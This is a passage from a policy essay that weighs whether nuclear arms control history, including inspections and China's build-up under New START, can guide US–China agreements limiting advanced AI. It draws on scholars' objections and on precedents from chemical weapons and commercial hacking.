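Some scholars would give the nuclear cases even less weight. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits advanced AI poorly. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons require facilities that outsiders can recognize, but military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors checking a limit would have to look deep into both countries' military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

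Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, makes a narrower objection in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He thinks governments can borrow red lines and crisis hotlines from nuclear arms control but can't inspect a model as they would a reactor. He also doubts that denying China technology gives the United States much leverage, because a Chinese chipmaker was producing advanced phone chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. Amir would settle for limits that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is similarly hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear weapons systems, and Washington and Beijing already have one such agreement.

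These are strong objections to copying nuclear inspections, but weaker ones to using the record to predict how Beijing would respond to an offer. If McGuire is right that China would treat an AI limit as arms control, its officials will bring the same suspicions to the talks even though the technology is different.

China's record on chemical weapons and commercial hacking is probably a better guide to an AI agreement than the number of nuclear missiles it has. China has accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, even though chemical plants, like AI companies, have commercial secrets to protect. Chinese hacking for trade secrets fell after the 2015 agreement with Obama, although it was profitable and easy to hide.

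If nuclear history is no guide to AI, China's build-up under New START can't support Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause. He would instead need evidence about China's AI companies and the officials who regulate them.
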